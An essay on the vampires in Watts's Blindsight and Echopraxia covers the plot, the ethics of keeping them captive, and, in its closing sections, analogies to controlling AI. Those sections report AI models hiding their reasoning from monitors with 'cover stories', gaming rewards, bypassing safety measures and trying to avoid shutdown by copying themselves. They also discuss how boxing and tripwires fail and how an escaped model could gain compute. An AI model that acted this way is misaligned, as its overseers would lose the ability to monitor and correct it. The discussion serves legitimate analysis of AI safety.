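Either way, a middle-aged biologist was probably able to kill such a fast animal mainly because Portia had been improving his body as well as his mind. Valerie may also have misjudged him, since for months he had always been too frightened to look at her.

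It is just possible that Valerie let herself be killed. The patch was already inside Brüks and would work without her, and she had predicted people's behaviour well enough until then. But she had little to gain by dying. She could have gone on adjusting the infection, protected Brüks on his journey and met the first vampires he cured. The simplest explanation is that she had come to depend on a mind she didn't fully understand, and that it turned on her.

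Brüks then steps off a cliff to stop Portia from using him. Portia spends weeks repairing his body, then walks it east towards whatever is left of civilisation.

### Are the vampires too powerful?

A reviewer on The Motte enjoyed the book but found Valerie "ridiculously omnipotent". She reprograms people, cures herself, joins a rebellion with vampires she can't stand to meet and outwits a superhuman hive mind. Another member of the forum kept losing immersion in the story because her unlikely gambles always succeeded.

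The reviewer also calls Valerie's plan absurdly convoluted. She couldn't have known what was on Icarus or whether it could infect a human being, and if she was clever enough to reprogram an alien, she could have stayed on Earth and made a virus to do the same job. This is a good objection if she fixed the plan in advance, but it matters less if she was improvising. If success takes ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working, a plan with no alternatives succeeds about 11% of the time. With an equally good second option at every step, each step works 96% of the time and the whole plan 66% of the time. The reviewer accepts that the monks were playing it by ear, and Valerie could have been doing the same. It is harder to explain why she didn't make a virus on Earth. Perhaps she couldn't have made one without Portia, but the novel gives no clear reason why not.

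Another commenter asks why the keepers didn't take simpler precautions, and says that anyone who created such a predator should break its back before talking to it. This would have made the massacre much harder, but it might not have saved Bhar. Valerie killed her by speaking, after preparing her with clicks and taps that Valerie could have made with only a jaw and a finger. The keepers could have prevented that only by never sharing a room with Valerie and distrusting every sound she made.

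The most serious objection, raised by the reviewer, is that if Valerie can beat the human race in a world full of right angles, despite every handicap the company could give her, her ancestors should never have died out when people started building houses. Part of the answer is that her keepers gave her opportunities her ancestors lacked. She learned how seizures work from people who studied them, and they became her victims because they sat with her day after day, which no Stone Age villager would have done. They also exposed her to right angles many times, in measured amounts, and stopped each time before it killed her.

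But an ancient vampire could have exposed itself to crosses gradually. A metre-wide cross fills only about six degrees of the view from ten metres away and about fourteen degrees from four metres. A hungry vampire could have sat in the dark outside a hut and moved a little closer each night. It would have had to suspect that this would work, and one mistake would have left it convulsing within reach of people who wanted it dead. Vampires lived alone, so one that succeeded would have had nobody to teach. Even so, the subspecies had centuries to try, and only one vampire had to succeed and leave descendants who could watch how it was done.

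## Vampires on Earth and the morality of keeping them captive

At the end of *Blindsight*, Siri Keeton is alone in the shuttle *Charybdis* on a decades-long fall towards home. He knows nothing about Valerie or her genetic patch, and most of what he knows about Earth comes from the radio. From this he concludes that vampires are taking over the planet, and he declines to condemn them. "Not genocide," he says. "Just the righting of an ancient wrong." He may be wrong about both the facts and the morality.

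### What Siri hears

Siri can't sleep through the whole journey, because a hibernating body doesn't repair the damage done by its own traces of radioactive material. The shuttle therefore wakes him for one hour in every ten thousand, or about once every fourteen months, which would give him roughly eight hours awake over nine years. The onboard computer also passes on any chatter from home that came in while he slept, though all of it is about half a year old when it arrives.

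As Siri Keeton travels back toward Earth in *Blindsight*, the broadcasts he picks up change. He can't remember when he last heard music, and most of what remains is traffic control and telemetry. Occasionally he hears a nearly panicked voice from a ship fleeing into deep space with others behind it, and the signal soon cuts out. Sometimes he hears something a bit like music, discordant and full of familiar clicks and pops, and it terrifies him.

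Siri only infers that vampires are behind what he hears. The missing music is weak evidence, since he says that Earth moved most of its traffic to narrow beams and optical fibre generations ago. The chases could be war, piracy or policing. Only the clicks point to vampires, presumably because Sarasti clicked. But Siri spent months under Sarasti, who eventually attacked him, so clicks might frighten him now whatever made them. If the clicks do come from vampires, radio would suit them because they could talk without being in the same room.

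Siri's father, Colonel Jim Moore, has also sent a letter, broadcast in all directions because he didn't know where Siri was. Siri's mother, Helen, is dead. She had been living in Heaven, a virtual world for people who have given up on the real one, and Heaven has either failed or fallen to saboteurs. Siri first suspects the Realists, militants who oppose Heaven, but his father seems to suspect somebody else. Moore mentions growing unrest, and a birth rate that is rising after a generation of decline, which seems to trouble him. Siri takes the letter as a warning to stay away, but admits that Sarasti's attack wrecked his ability to read people and that he may be imagining things.

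Watts leaves open why a rising birth rate would be bad news. The vampires may have started managing humans as a herd, since predators need prey who breed quickly. But FizerPharm cured their need for human flesh, so they have much less reason to farm people than their ancestors did. The figure might instead include newborn vampires, or people may be having children again as Heaven becomes less attractive.

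### Earth from closer up

*The Colonel* (Watts, 2014), a story set just before *Echopraxia*, follows Moore on Earth fourteen years after the alien probes. No vampire appears in it, and none is mentioned among Moore's assignments. His job is to judge the danger from hive minds like the Bicamerals, and in the opening scene he gasses thirteen insurgents in Ecuador just after they have merged. His other assignments include armed separatists at sea and Realist raids.

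Most hives are illegal in this world. Lianna Lutterodt, the Bicameral monks' interpreter, tells Moore that people get scared when things they can't understand control their lives. Yet the same society keeps vampires in its laboratories and put one in command of a starship, though people can hardly understand vampires any better. The most likely reason for the difference is that people can control vampires by withholding a drug they need, but have no such drug to withhold from a hive.

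The story also makes the letter hard to date. Helen is still alive in it, fourteen years after the probes, and Moore visits her in Heaven. Siri gets the news of her death after "almost fourteen years", and the message had already spent about six months on the way. This works only if Siri is counting from some later event, such as the launch of *Theseus*. Even then, Moore goes from the end of the story to the monastery and on into space, so he probably sent the letter during that voyage or after it. By that time, according to SuperSummary, he was growing detached and claimed to hear Siri's voice in faint signals from the edge of the solar system. That would explain why the letter rambles, and it makes Moore a doubtful witness. (Watts published *Blindsight* eight years before *The Colonel*, and may just not have squared the dates.)

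Civilisation collapses in *Echopraxia*, but SuperSummary attributes this to the loss of Icarus and the energy it supplied. Power cuts alone could silence radio stations, shut down Heaven and send people fleeing in ships. Some vampires are certainly loose, and they would find a dark, disorganised planet easier to hunt on. But they still can't stand one another, so any joint conquest would probably have to wait for Valerie's patch to spread. Siri may be right that vampires are taking over but overestimate how far they have got.

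He thinks he could be the only sentient being in the universe by the time he gets home. Watts was planning something less bleak, at least for the family. In *Jewels and Cataracts* he says a third novel, *Omniscience*, would open with father and son, or "what's left of them", reuniting decades after the fall of Icarus.

Siri's whole account may also be an alien fabrication, as *Echopraxia* hints. If so, the aliens have told Earth a story in which humanity deserves to lose, and an enemy might well want people to believe that.

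### An ancient wrong

Siri argues, roughly, that vampires rather than humans were meant to inherit the Earth. They were cleverer, and evolution was already removing their self-awareness, which he now considers a wasteful distraction. Then the crucifix glitch drove them extinct, leaving the Earth to the wrong species. Half a million years after the two lines split, people brought vampires back and used the glitch to force them to work. In Siri's view, if vampires now take the planet, they are only taking what was theirs.

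But evolution has no purpose, so no creature was meant to inherit the Earth. FizerPharm's speaker rightly calls natural selection the survival of the least inadequate. The vampires' extinction wasn't obviously a wrong either, because it happened when people built houses and the vampires could no longer reach the people inside. The speaker guesses that our ancestors soon noticed what crosses did, so the extinction may have been partly deliberate, but building a house to avoid being eaten is self-defence. No living vampire suffered the extinction, since the company revived a kind of creature, not the individuals who died out.

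The treatment of the revived vampires is much harder to defend. Siri wonders how he would feel "if my disability had been used to keep me leashed", and the comparison is closer than he spells out. Suppose a company had treated his childhood epilepsy with tablets instead of surgery, on condition that he worked for it until he died. FizerPharm plans to treat vampires on the same terms, without asking for their consent.

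### Predators

*Credible Creatures in Space* describes Watts's vampires as predators rather than monsters, part shark and part chess grandmaster. The comparison is a good one because we hold grandmasters responsible for what they do but don't blame sharks.

Confining vampires can be justified without blaming them. They evolved to hunt people, and an ordinary person could hardly stop one that had started. Public health authorities sometimes isolate a person with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong, and they can justify it if the danger is real and nothing milder would work. The same test applies to a captive vampire. Siri's remark that we can't blame predators for being predators is a reason not to punish vampires, but it isn't a reason to set them free.

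Safety is the strongest argument on the human side, but it justifies much less than what FizerPharm does. It doesn't justify making vampires earn their medicine, just as a hospital that isolates a patient doesn't make him earn his. Safety might justify confining the vampires already alive, but it can't justify breeding a commercial batch, because FizerPharm created the danger.

The company also had milder options. Builders can make rooms without crosses, as the observation room in *Echopraxia* shows. Vampires could have lived in rounded buildings with curved screens and never needed antiEuclideans. A reader commenting under *Worst Date Ever* points out that vampires do intellectual work, most of which they could do from a distance. Disability scholars often distinguish an impairment, which is in the body, from the disability that badly designed surroundings add to it. The crucifix glitch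 is an impairment, and the company added the disability by housing vampires among right angles, then sold them the treatment.

### Products

FizerPharm's speaker talks about vampires as merchandise and never defends owning them. One possible defence is that these particular vampires would not exist if the company had left the genes alone, so they can't complain that the company made them. If a vampire's life is worth living, the company seems to have done it a favour. The philosopher Derek Parfit studied arguments of this kind as the non-identity problem, and they are hard to answer.

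Here, though, the argument applies only to creating the vampires. Parents also bring a child into existence, but the child doesn't owe them a lifetime of labour in return. Each time the company threatens to withhold a dose, it does something new to a vampire who already exists and would be better off without the threat.

The speaker's own account weakens the company's claim. He credits evolution with designing vampires and says that the genes lie dormant in most of us. If owning the genes meant owning whoever carries them, FizerPharm would have a claim on most of his audience. Another reader of *Worst Date Ever* imagined that a vampire who tried to quit its job would be accused of using its own genes without permission.

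The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and forced labour in the United States except as punishment for a crime. The first vampires were convicts from Texas, so a company lawyer might have found an argument for putting them to work, though the speaker cheerfully admits that many of the prisoners he used were innocent. The vampires in the commercial batch haven't been born yet, so they have no convictions to support that argument.

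### Persons

The best evidence that vampires are persons is that some of them were once ordinary people. The Texas prisoners had names and families before the treatment, and it is hard to say at which injection they would have lost the right not to be property. Vampires also interbred with humans, and in *Sarasti Lives* Watts describes the end of their line as partly a "reintegration into the human baseline", which would make them our relatives.

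According to the speaker, "a few little old ladies" think vampires don't deserve a special status. They say that vampires are just cannibals with a consistent set of deformities, and that nobody treats children with Down's syndrome as a separate species. If they are right, vampires are human beings with a medical condition and already have whatever rights other humans have.

*Of Course There Are Werewolves and Vampires* (2013), an American Quarterly article on the television series *True Blood*, treats vampire films and series as one of the main ways Hollywood has dealt with social difference since the 1920s and 1930s. Watts's talk does some of this too. The speaker explains that one vampire on his slides isn't pale because he was African-American, "like so many of our captive subjects", a joke about American prisons. But the parallel with a persecuted minority is limited, because people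 usually object to prejudice on the grounds that the fear is unfounded, and Valerie's keepers had good reason to fear her.

A creature without a conscience may still have rights, even if it can't respect other people's. The speaker unintentionally supports this when he says that all children are clinical sociopaths until about the age of two, since nobody thinks toddlers can be bought and sold. Human psychopaths also keep their rights, although they can lose their liberty if they hurt someone.

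Siri raises a more serious doubt, because he thinks vampires had only a dreamlike awareness and were on their way to having none. If moral standing depends on being able to feel, the leash would not wrong a vampire who felt nothing. In one paragraph Siri sympathises with the vampires, imagining the humiliation of serving creatures who had once been food. In the next he imagines being an utterly rational predator that feels nothing, and such a creature could not be humiliated. He has no way of knowing which is true, and neither had the company. It would have been wiser to assume that vampires could suffer, because wrongly assuming they couldn't would have harmed only them.

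If vampires are persons, some confinement may still be permissible, since societies detain dangerous people, ideally with a hearing and regular review. It would not be permissible to make them for sale or to ration their medicine.

### Whether guilt excuses the destruction

Reviving vampires was certainly foolish. The 2014 review *The vampire in serious science-fiction*, from Interweave Consulting, remarks drily that bringing back your species' top predator, leash or no leash, "might not be the smartest option". Siri goes further and says "We did it to ourselves", but it was FizerPharm that did it, with help from Texas, the regulators and the customers. The people on the fleeing ships may have had no part in it, and some are presumably children.

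A captive may use force to get free. That arguably justifies Valerie's attack on the facility, though killing Sachita Bhar by making her picture a cross looks more like revenge. It doesn't justify hunting down ships that are running away. The vampires had a claim to their freedom, the formula for the drug and somewhere to live, and killing everyone gives them nothing more that they were owed.

Alien Djinn Romances (2014), a blog on romance and fantastic fiction, argues that superior strength or intelligence does not entitle a species to ignore the rights of another sapient species. The blog isn't discussing Siri, but the principle applies to his talk of a birthright, which amounts to saying that the better hunter should have won. By the same principle, holding the drug did not entitle humans to enslave vampires, and being cleverer does not entitle vampires to exterminate humans.

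Siri's two excuses for the vampires also contradict each other. If vampires are animals following their nature, we can't blame them, but they aren't righting a wrong either. If they are persons with a just grievance, we can judge what they do about it.

*Countering Anthropocentrism* (Pichnicka-Trivedi, 2025) is a study of vampire stories whose 53 entries include Watts's two novels. Pichnicka-Trivedi reads the stories through the relations between a Monster, a Hero and a Victim, and asks which of them has the power to act and which the story presents favourably. In Siri's last pages the vampires play all three parts. He remembers Sarasti as a lion among lambs (Monster), then pities the creatures on the leash (Victim), and finally has them reclaiming their inheritance (Hero). Pichnicka-Trivedi also looks for what a story leaves out. No vampire speaks in the chapter, so it is Siri who makes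 their claim to the Earth for them.

Siri Keeton has personal reasons for his verdict. He says he had more in common with Sarasti than with any human, and he describes his own operation as the day his parents killed their only child. He has only recently recovered the ability to feel for other people, and he now feels some sympathy for the vampires. Still, by his own account they are barely conscious, and he may come home to find himself the last creature able to feel anything. If he believes that, the loss would be far greater than any wrong it was supposed to put right. He says he has tried to take comfort in his verdict and finds it difficult.

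## What the vampires suggest about controlling smarter machines

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, published thirteen years before *Blindsight*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would soon create minds greater than their own and would be unable to keep them confined. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He expected them to come from computers, networks or devices that join people to machines, but he also listed biology as a fourth route. Watts's vampires fit the fourth, since FizerPharm creates them by activating dormant genes in people.

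### A prisoner who gives good advice

Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who accepted that superhuman machines would be a threat but thought that rules or physical confinement would let people use their results safely. Vinge replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. Over a few years of his own time, Vinge says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set him free.

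The prisoner escapes through the advice he gives, which is the only reason his masters keep him. They could cut the data link and be perfectly safe, but then he would be no use to them.

Vampires lack the millionfold speed advantage that Vinge gives his prisoner. Vinge calls mere speed "weak superhumanity" and doubts that it is the most important kind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A vampire that sees both readings of a Necker cube at once has a different kind of advantage, though a much smaller one than a person has over a dog. Valerie escapes without the prisoner's speed, but she shares a room with her keepers. She prepares Sachita Bhar for the fatal seizure with clicks and taps that would never reach someone at the far end of a narrow data link, so her breakout is weaker support for Vinge than it looks.

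Vinge thought rules would work no better than confinement. Any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the dangerous version. FizerPharm faces the same choice, since it could keep vampires in rounded buildings without the drug, but a vampire that can walk into a customer's boardroom will sell better. Vinge also expected bans to fail, because they would only ensure that somebody else got the machines first. The company's speaker, who has foreign governments bidding to host his research, would no doubt agree, though he has a commercial interest in doing so.

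### What a mind can do and what it wants

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides safeguards into two groups. Capability control restricts what a system can do, while motivation selection, as EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines it, influences what the system wants to do. Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing confines the system where it can do no harm, stunting keeps it less capable than it could be, incentives give it reasons to behave, and tripwires detect an attempted escape and react automatically. According to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thinks people must have their control methods in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful to restrain.

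Every safeguard in the novels falls under capability control.

| Safeguard | Bostrom's heading | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement in a research facility | Boxing | Keeps vampires away from the public |
| Isolation from other vampires | Boxing | Stops them passing messages |
| Control of the drug | Incentive | Makes disobedience costly |
| The glitch in an escaped vampire | Tripwire | Causes a seizure once the drug wears off |
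| Hostility between vampires | Stunting | Makes teamwork too dangerous |
| Staff watching for trouble | Tripwire, though a slow one | Warns the keepers, if they understand what they see |

The drug is an incentive method, so it doesn't belong in the other family, even though it works on a vampire's decisions. In a passage quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom describes such methods as relying on "strongly convergent instrumental reasons not to engage in harmful behavior". The reasons are convergent because they apply whatever the agent ultimately wants. A vampire who wants to do mathematics and one who wants to eat the staff both need to avoid seizures. The drug doesn't change a vampire's aims, so they remain when this form of control fails.

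Even if people instilled the vampires' hostility toward one another, as the reviewer on The Motte suspects, that motive doesn't make vampires any better disposed toward people.

FizerPharm came closest to changing what vampires want when it fixed the protein deficiency that had forced them to eat people. The fix removed one reason to kill but gave them no reason not to, and if Brüks was right about why Valerie's skin flushed, it left their hunting instinct in place.

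The company had other options. Bostrom describes four kinds of motivation selection. Direct specification means writing down rules or goals for the system to follow. Domesticity means giving it aims so modest that it has no use for wide power. Indirect normativity means telling it how to work out what to value. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already decent and making it more intelligent.

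FizerPharm made its vampires out of people, who were ideal material for augmentation, but as Donnie Maass's scores for logic rose, his already low empathy fell further. Yet Watts's speaker says that savants and sociopaths each show only one or two pieces of the vampire inheritance. If some people have the savant's abilities without the sociopath's lack of empathy, a vampire with a conscience might be possible. The speaker doesn't consider this, and he would probably see a conscience as a defect, since he lists lack of conscience among the qualities that lead to success in business.

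Giving vampires a conscience would raise its own moral problem. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that some of what developers now do to AI systems in training would be unacceptable if done to humans. He wants people to think about influencing AI's values much as they think about influencing each other, where they accept rational debate and reject brainwashing. Rewriting an adult prisoner's motives would look a lot like brainwashing. The commercial vampires were still gestating, so the company would have been forming their character, as parents partly do, rather than replacing it. But it would have chosen that character to suit its customers, which few parents do.

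Capability control may still be worth having while people look for something better. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, without providing a safe way to use it fully. Meanwhile, somebody less careful may build an unrestricted one. The value of the delay depends on how the keepers use it. FizerPharm used it to prepare a launch.

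### Answers nobody can check

Even if a vampire never tries to escape and wishes nobody harm, its owner still can't check its answers, because he bought it to solve problems that he couldn't. Better locks wouldn't help him, and a kinder vampire would help only if he could tell that it was kind.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, isolates this problem by assuming that the stronger mind obeys. He writes short memoirs for imaginary humans who loyally serve ants. In one, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they are helpless when the ants start dying. In another they do study it, but may only tell the ants what they have learned. The ants can understand where food is but not what infection is, so a fungus kills them anyway. In a third the humans may act, but only in ways that an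 ant would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the nest but can't make an antifungal.

In the nastiest memoir, the humans can do as they like and have a strong desire to kill anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies so that they can kill as many as possible. Some ants get eaten. The ants don't know that the farms exist and could not understand the idea if somebody tried to explain it.

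If the ants insist on understanding what their helpers do, they lose most of the help, but otherwise they can't tell an antifungal from an anteater farm until it is too late. The crew of *Theseus* chose not to insist on understanding. When Sarasti turned the ship towards Rorschach, Szpindel reasoned that there would be no point in having a vampire whom people could second-guess.

Vampires are much closer to us than we are to ants. Conitzer discusses a milder possibility, in which people could still weigh in on a superior mind's decisions with a lot of effort and help. This fits Sarasti better. Sarasti can tell Siri that the screaming faces in his quarters are statistics and explain how the display works, but Siri still can't read them. An hour later, Siri has to leave the ship on Sarasti's word that the battle is lost.

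An owner who can't check an answer can still check the adviser's record. A simple rule from probability, Laplace's rule of succession, says that after n good answers and no bad ones, the chance that the next is good is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose the harm from a bad answer would be a thousand times the benefit from a good one. The owner should then act only if the chance of a good answer is above 1,000 in 1,001. He needs about a thousand good answers in a row to reach that, which a patient owner could collect. But the rule assumes that every answer is equally likely to be good, and a vampire who intends to mislead its owner once will choose when to do it, and would give a thousand honest answers about small matters first.

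The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, hoped in the 1960s for a way round this. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Its makers would then have to judge its advice on how to control it, and bad advice on that subject would do the most damage. If vampires did invent the story about garlic, people have already relied on a predator's advice about how to stay safe from it.

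### The laboratories in late 2026

AI companies now face a real version of this problem. Madison Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who knew of debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for the news site Axios. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some people want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how widely staff share these views.

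The companies already depend on such models for work that people could not do alone. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. FizerPharm promised its customers much the same kind of help. But other people can check a proof step by step, even if they could never have found it.

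Dependence is therefore less dangerous where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case. The crew of *Theseus* could not have checked in this way whether to approach Rorschach, and few political questions allow such a check. A correct proof is also weak evidence of how the system that found it will behave elsewhere. According to Mills, unreleased models were also responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

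Restricting a model to internal use is a form of boxing. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and *Echopraxia* illustrates why. Valerie's confinement protected the public for a while, but it put her in daily contact with the researchers she meant to harm. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would likewise give it the most access to the people and computers that control it, and perhaps a part in building its successor.

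The laboratories have also had trouble observing their models. Researchers used to rely on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that monitors could spot a dangerous plan. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" that satisfies the monitor. Similarly, Valerie's keepers could hear every tap she made but learned nothing from it. One researcher told Mills that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many present methods would then stop working.

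Insiders at the laboratories say all this to reporters, while the only person who speaks for FizerPharm in the talk is selling vampires. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Some employees still fear that executives will put profits first.

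### Watts on AI, and AI researchers on Watts

The FizerPharm speaker's claim that computers inherit their designers' limits has aged badly. Developers don't write out how a modern AI system thinks. They set up the training and find out afterwards what it has produced, which is closer to the speaker's account of vampires, whom evolution designed and the company merely revived. A machine has now proved what its makers could not. The speaker may still be right that machines pick up human blind spots, since language models learn from human writing, but the blind spots would come from that writing rather than from the designers.

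Watts's remarks suggest that he never believed in such a sharp divide. In an interview with milk magazine, he is surprised that nobody has built the digital wildlife from his novel *Maelstrom*. He says it would take only a self-replicating program with some genes and a source of random mutations, and someone willing to release it. Selection would then shape its abilities, as it shaped the vampires'. He also says that systems without consciousness already learn, converse and prove theorems.

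His first novel, *Starfish* (1999), deals more directly with the kind of AI that now exists. In the interview with John Knych, Watts describes its "headcheeses", slabs of cultured neurons that people train by reward. One runs the ventilation on the London Underground. It has learned to turn up the fans in response to a digital clock on the wall that happened to show the arrival times, though it appears to be responding to passengers getting off the trains. When vandals smash the clock, the fans stay off and people suffocate.

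The vampire novels leave out this half of Bostrom's scheme. The headcheese has no wish to escape and doesn't need to be restrained. Its trainers did try to shape what it would do, and they succeeded until the clock broke. Nobody could have seen the mistake by watching it before then, because the right lesson and the wrong one produced the same behaviour.

Watts insists that he is no expert. In *Underdog Overdrive* (2024), a post on his blog, he described The Atlantic's request for an essay on conscious AI as another request to discuss a subject he knew nothing about, and guessed that the piece was already out of date. In the essay, *Conscious AI Is the Second Scariest Kind*, he writes that everyone knows AIs are dangerous, but fewer people admit that they are intelligent, and fewer still that they might be conscious. He sometimes gets things wrong, as when he told Knych's book club that language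 models had hardly changed since the 1980s except in the computing power behind them. That leaves out the transformer, the 2017 design that today's models use.

Watts still has influence in the field. He told the club that people had gone into AI after reading *Blindsight*, and that one researcher calls him a favourite author "who he hopes is wrong". He says that a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink admired *The 21 Second God*, his story about a hive mind that goes wrong, and that the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney, who hopes to build a hive mind, admired it too. The attention worries him a little. He says he writes cautionary tales and that such readers "seem to be taking them as aspirational".

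*Blindsight*'s influence on discussions of AI seems to have very little to do with its vampires. When the book club asked Watts about language models, he talked about headcheeses and Rorschach, which holds fluent conversations without understanding them. He had put a vampire in the novel partly as a joke on people who take hard science fiction too seriously. He also needed a character to stand for one kind of consciousness, a dreamlike state in which several trains of thought run at once and nobody directs them. Reviewers who connect the book with AI also focus on other parts of it. Classics of Science Fiction (2026) says that chatbots have made it easier to accept intelligence without self-awareness, and that reading the novel now should make people more paranoid about AI. It dismisses the revived vampires as "comic book-level science".

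Published comparisons between the leash and the control of AI are hard to find. Carlsmith, who writes on AI safety, uses grizzly bears instead. He tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzlies until one ate him, and warns that an AI might deserve moral concern and still kill people. But bears can't plan like vampires, and the humans in Conitzer's comparison are far cleverer than the ants but devoted to them. A vampire is both cleverer than its keepers and hostile to them, which makes it a better model for the danger that worries Vinge.

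### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike vampires, AI did not evolve to eat people. Conitzer concedes a similar point about his ants, since people and ants both evolved, while AI is "of our own creation". Developers can try to choose a system's aims from the start, but training is also a kind of selection that rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the trainers meant. Mills reports that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and that some bypass safety measures if cheating raises the score.

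Hunger also matters less to the plot than one might expect. FizerPharm had already cured the vampires' need for human flesh, and Valerie has many other reasons to leave a laboratory. In his lecture, Carlsmith describes an argument he associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that power, resources and freedom are useful for almost any goal. If that is right, a machine could resist human control without anything like a predator's instincts.

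Evidence that real systems behave like this needs careful reading. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has told an anecdote about a chatbot trying to avoid being replaced, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) looked into the anecdote. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email saying that its owners were shutting it down because they no longer cared about that goal. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. When the magazine questioned Hinton, he fell back on the general argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will see that it needs to survive. He may well be right, but the test adds little support, because the researchers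 had given the chatbot both a reason to avoid shutdown and a way to do it.

A novelist has even more control over the outcome. Watts told Knych's club that he once tried to write a happy ending and "just about vomited". He also said a writer can find a respectable paper to support nearly any premise, and that he includes so many references mainly to protect himself from nitpickers. Valerie's success is therefore no evidence of how often a real captive would escape. A story can still expose a gap in an argument. A reader doesn't have to believe in Valerie to see why the speaker's claim that vampires will die without the drug doesn't follow. Vinge's house and Conitzer's ants are also invented, and they work the same way.

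AI systems also differ from vampires in that developers can copy them, which matters more for control. *Theseus* had one Sarasti and no replacement, which gave him leverage. A developer can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for, so it loses little by shutting one down, and it can test a risky request many times in simulation first. But the copies share every flaw. The captives in *Echopraxia* attacked together because similar minds with the same evidence reached the same conclusion. Two copies of a model are far more alike than two vampires and don't hate each other as vampires do, so asking both the same question is a poor way to catch a lie. Unlike an escaped vampire, an escaped model could also copy itself.

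Developers can also look inside a model and change it. FizerPharm learned most of what it knew about Donnie's brain from his autopsy, but a developer can read every number in a model, retrain it, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse. This is a large advantage, though smaller than it sounds, because developers can read the numbers without understanding them, which is partly why researchers came to rely on written reasoning. Developers can also correct only the faults they find. The operators of the Underground could have retrained their headcheese at any time before the clock broke, but they didn't know about its fault.

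AI models don't have the crucifix glitch. The nearest equivalent to the antiEuclidean drugs that vampires need is computing power, which a model needs to run and its developer supplies. A developer that withholds it also gives up the model's work, just as FizerPharm gives up a vampire's work by withholding the drugs. A model that gained access to somebody else's computers would no longer depend on its developer for computing power, like a vampire who had learned to make antiEuclideans.
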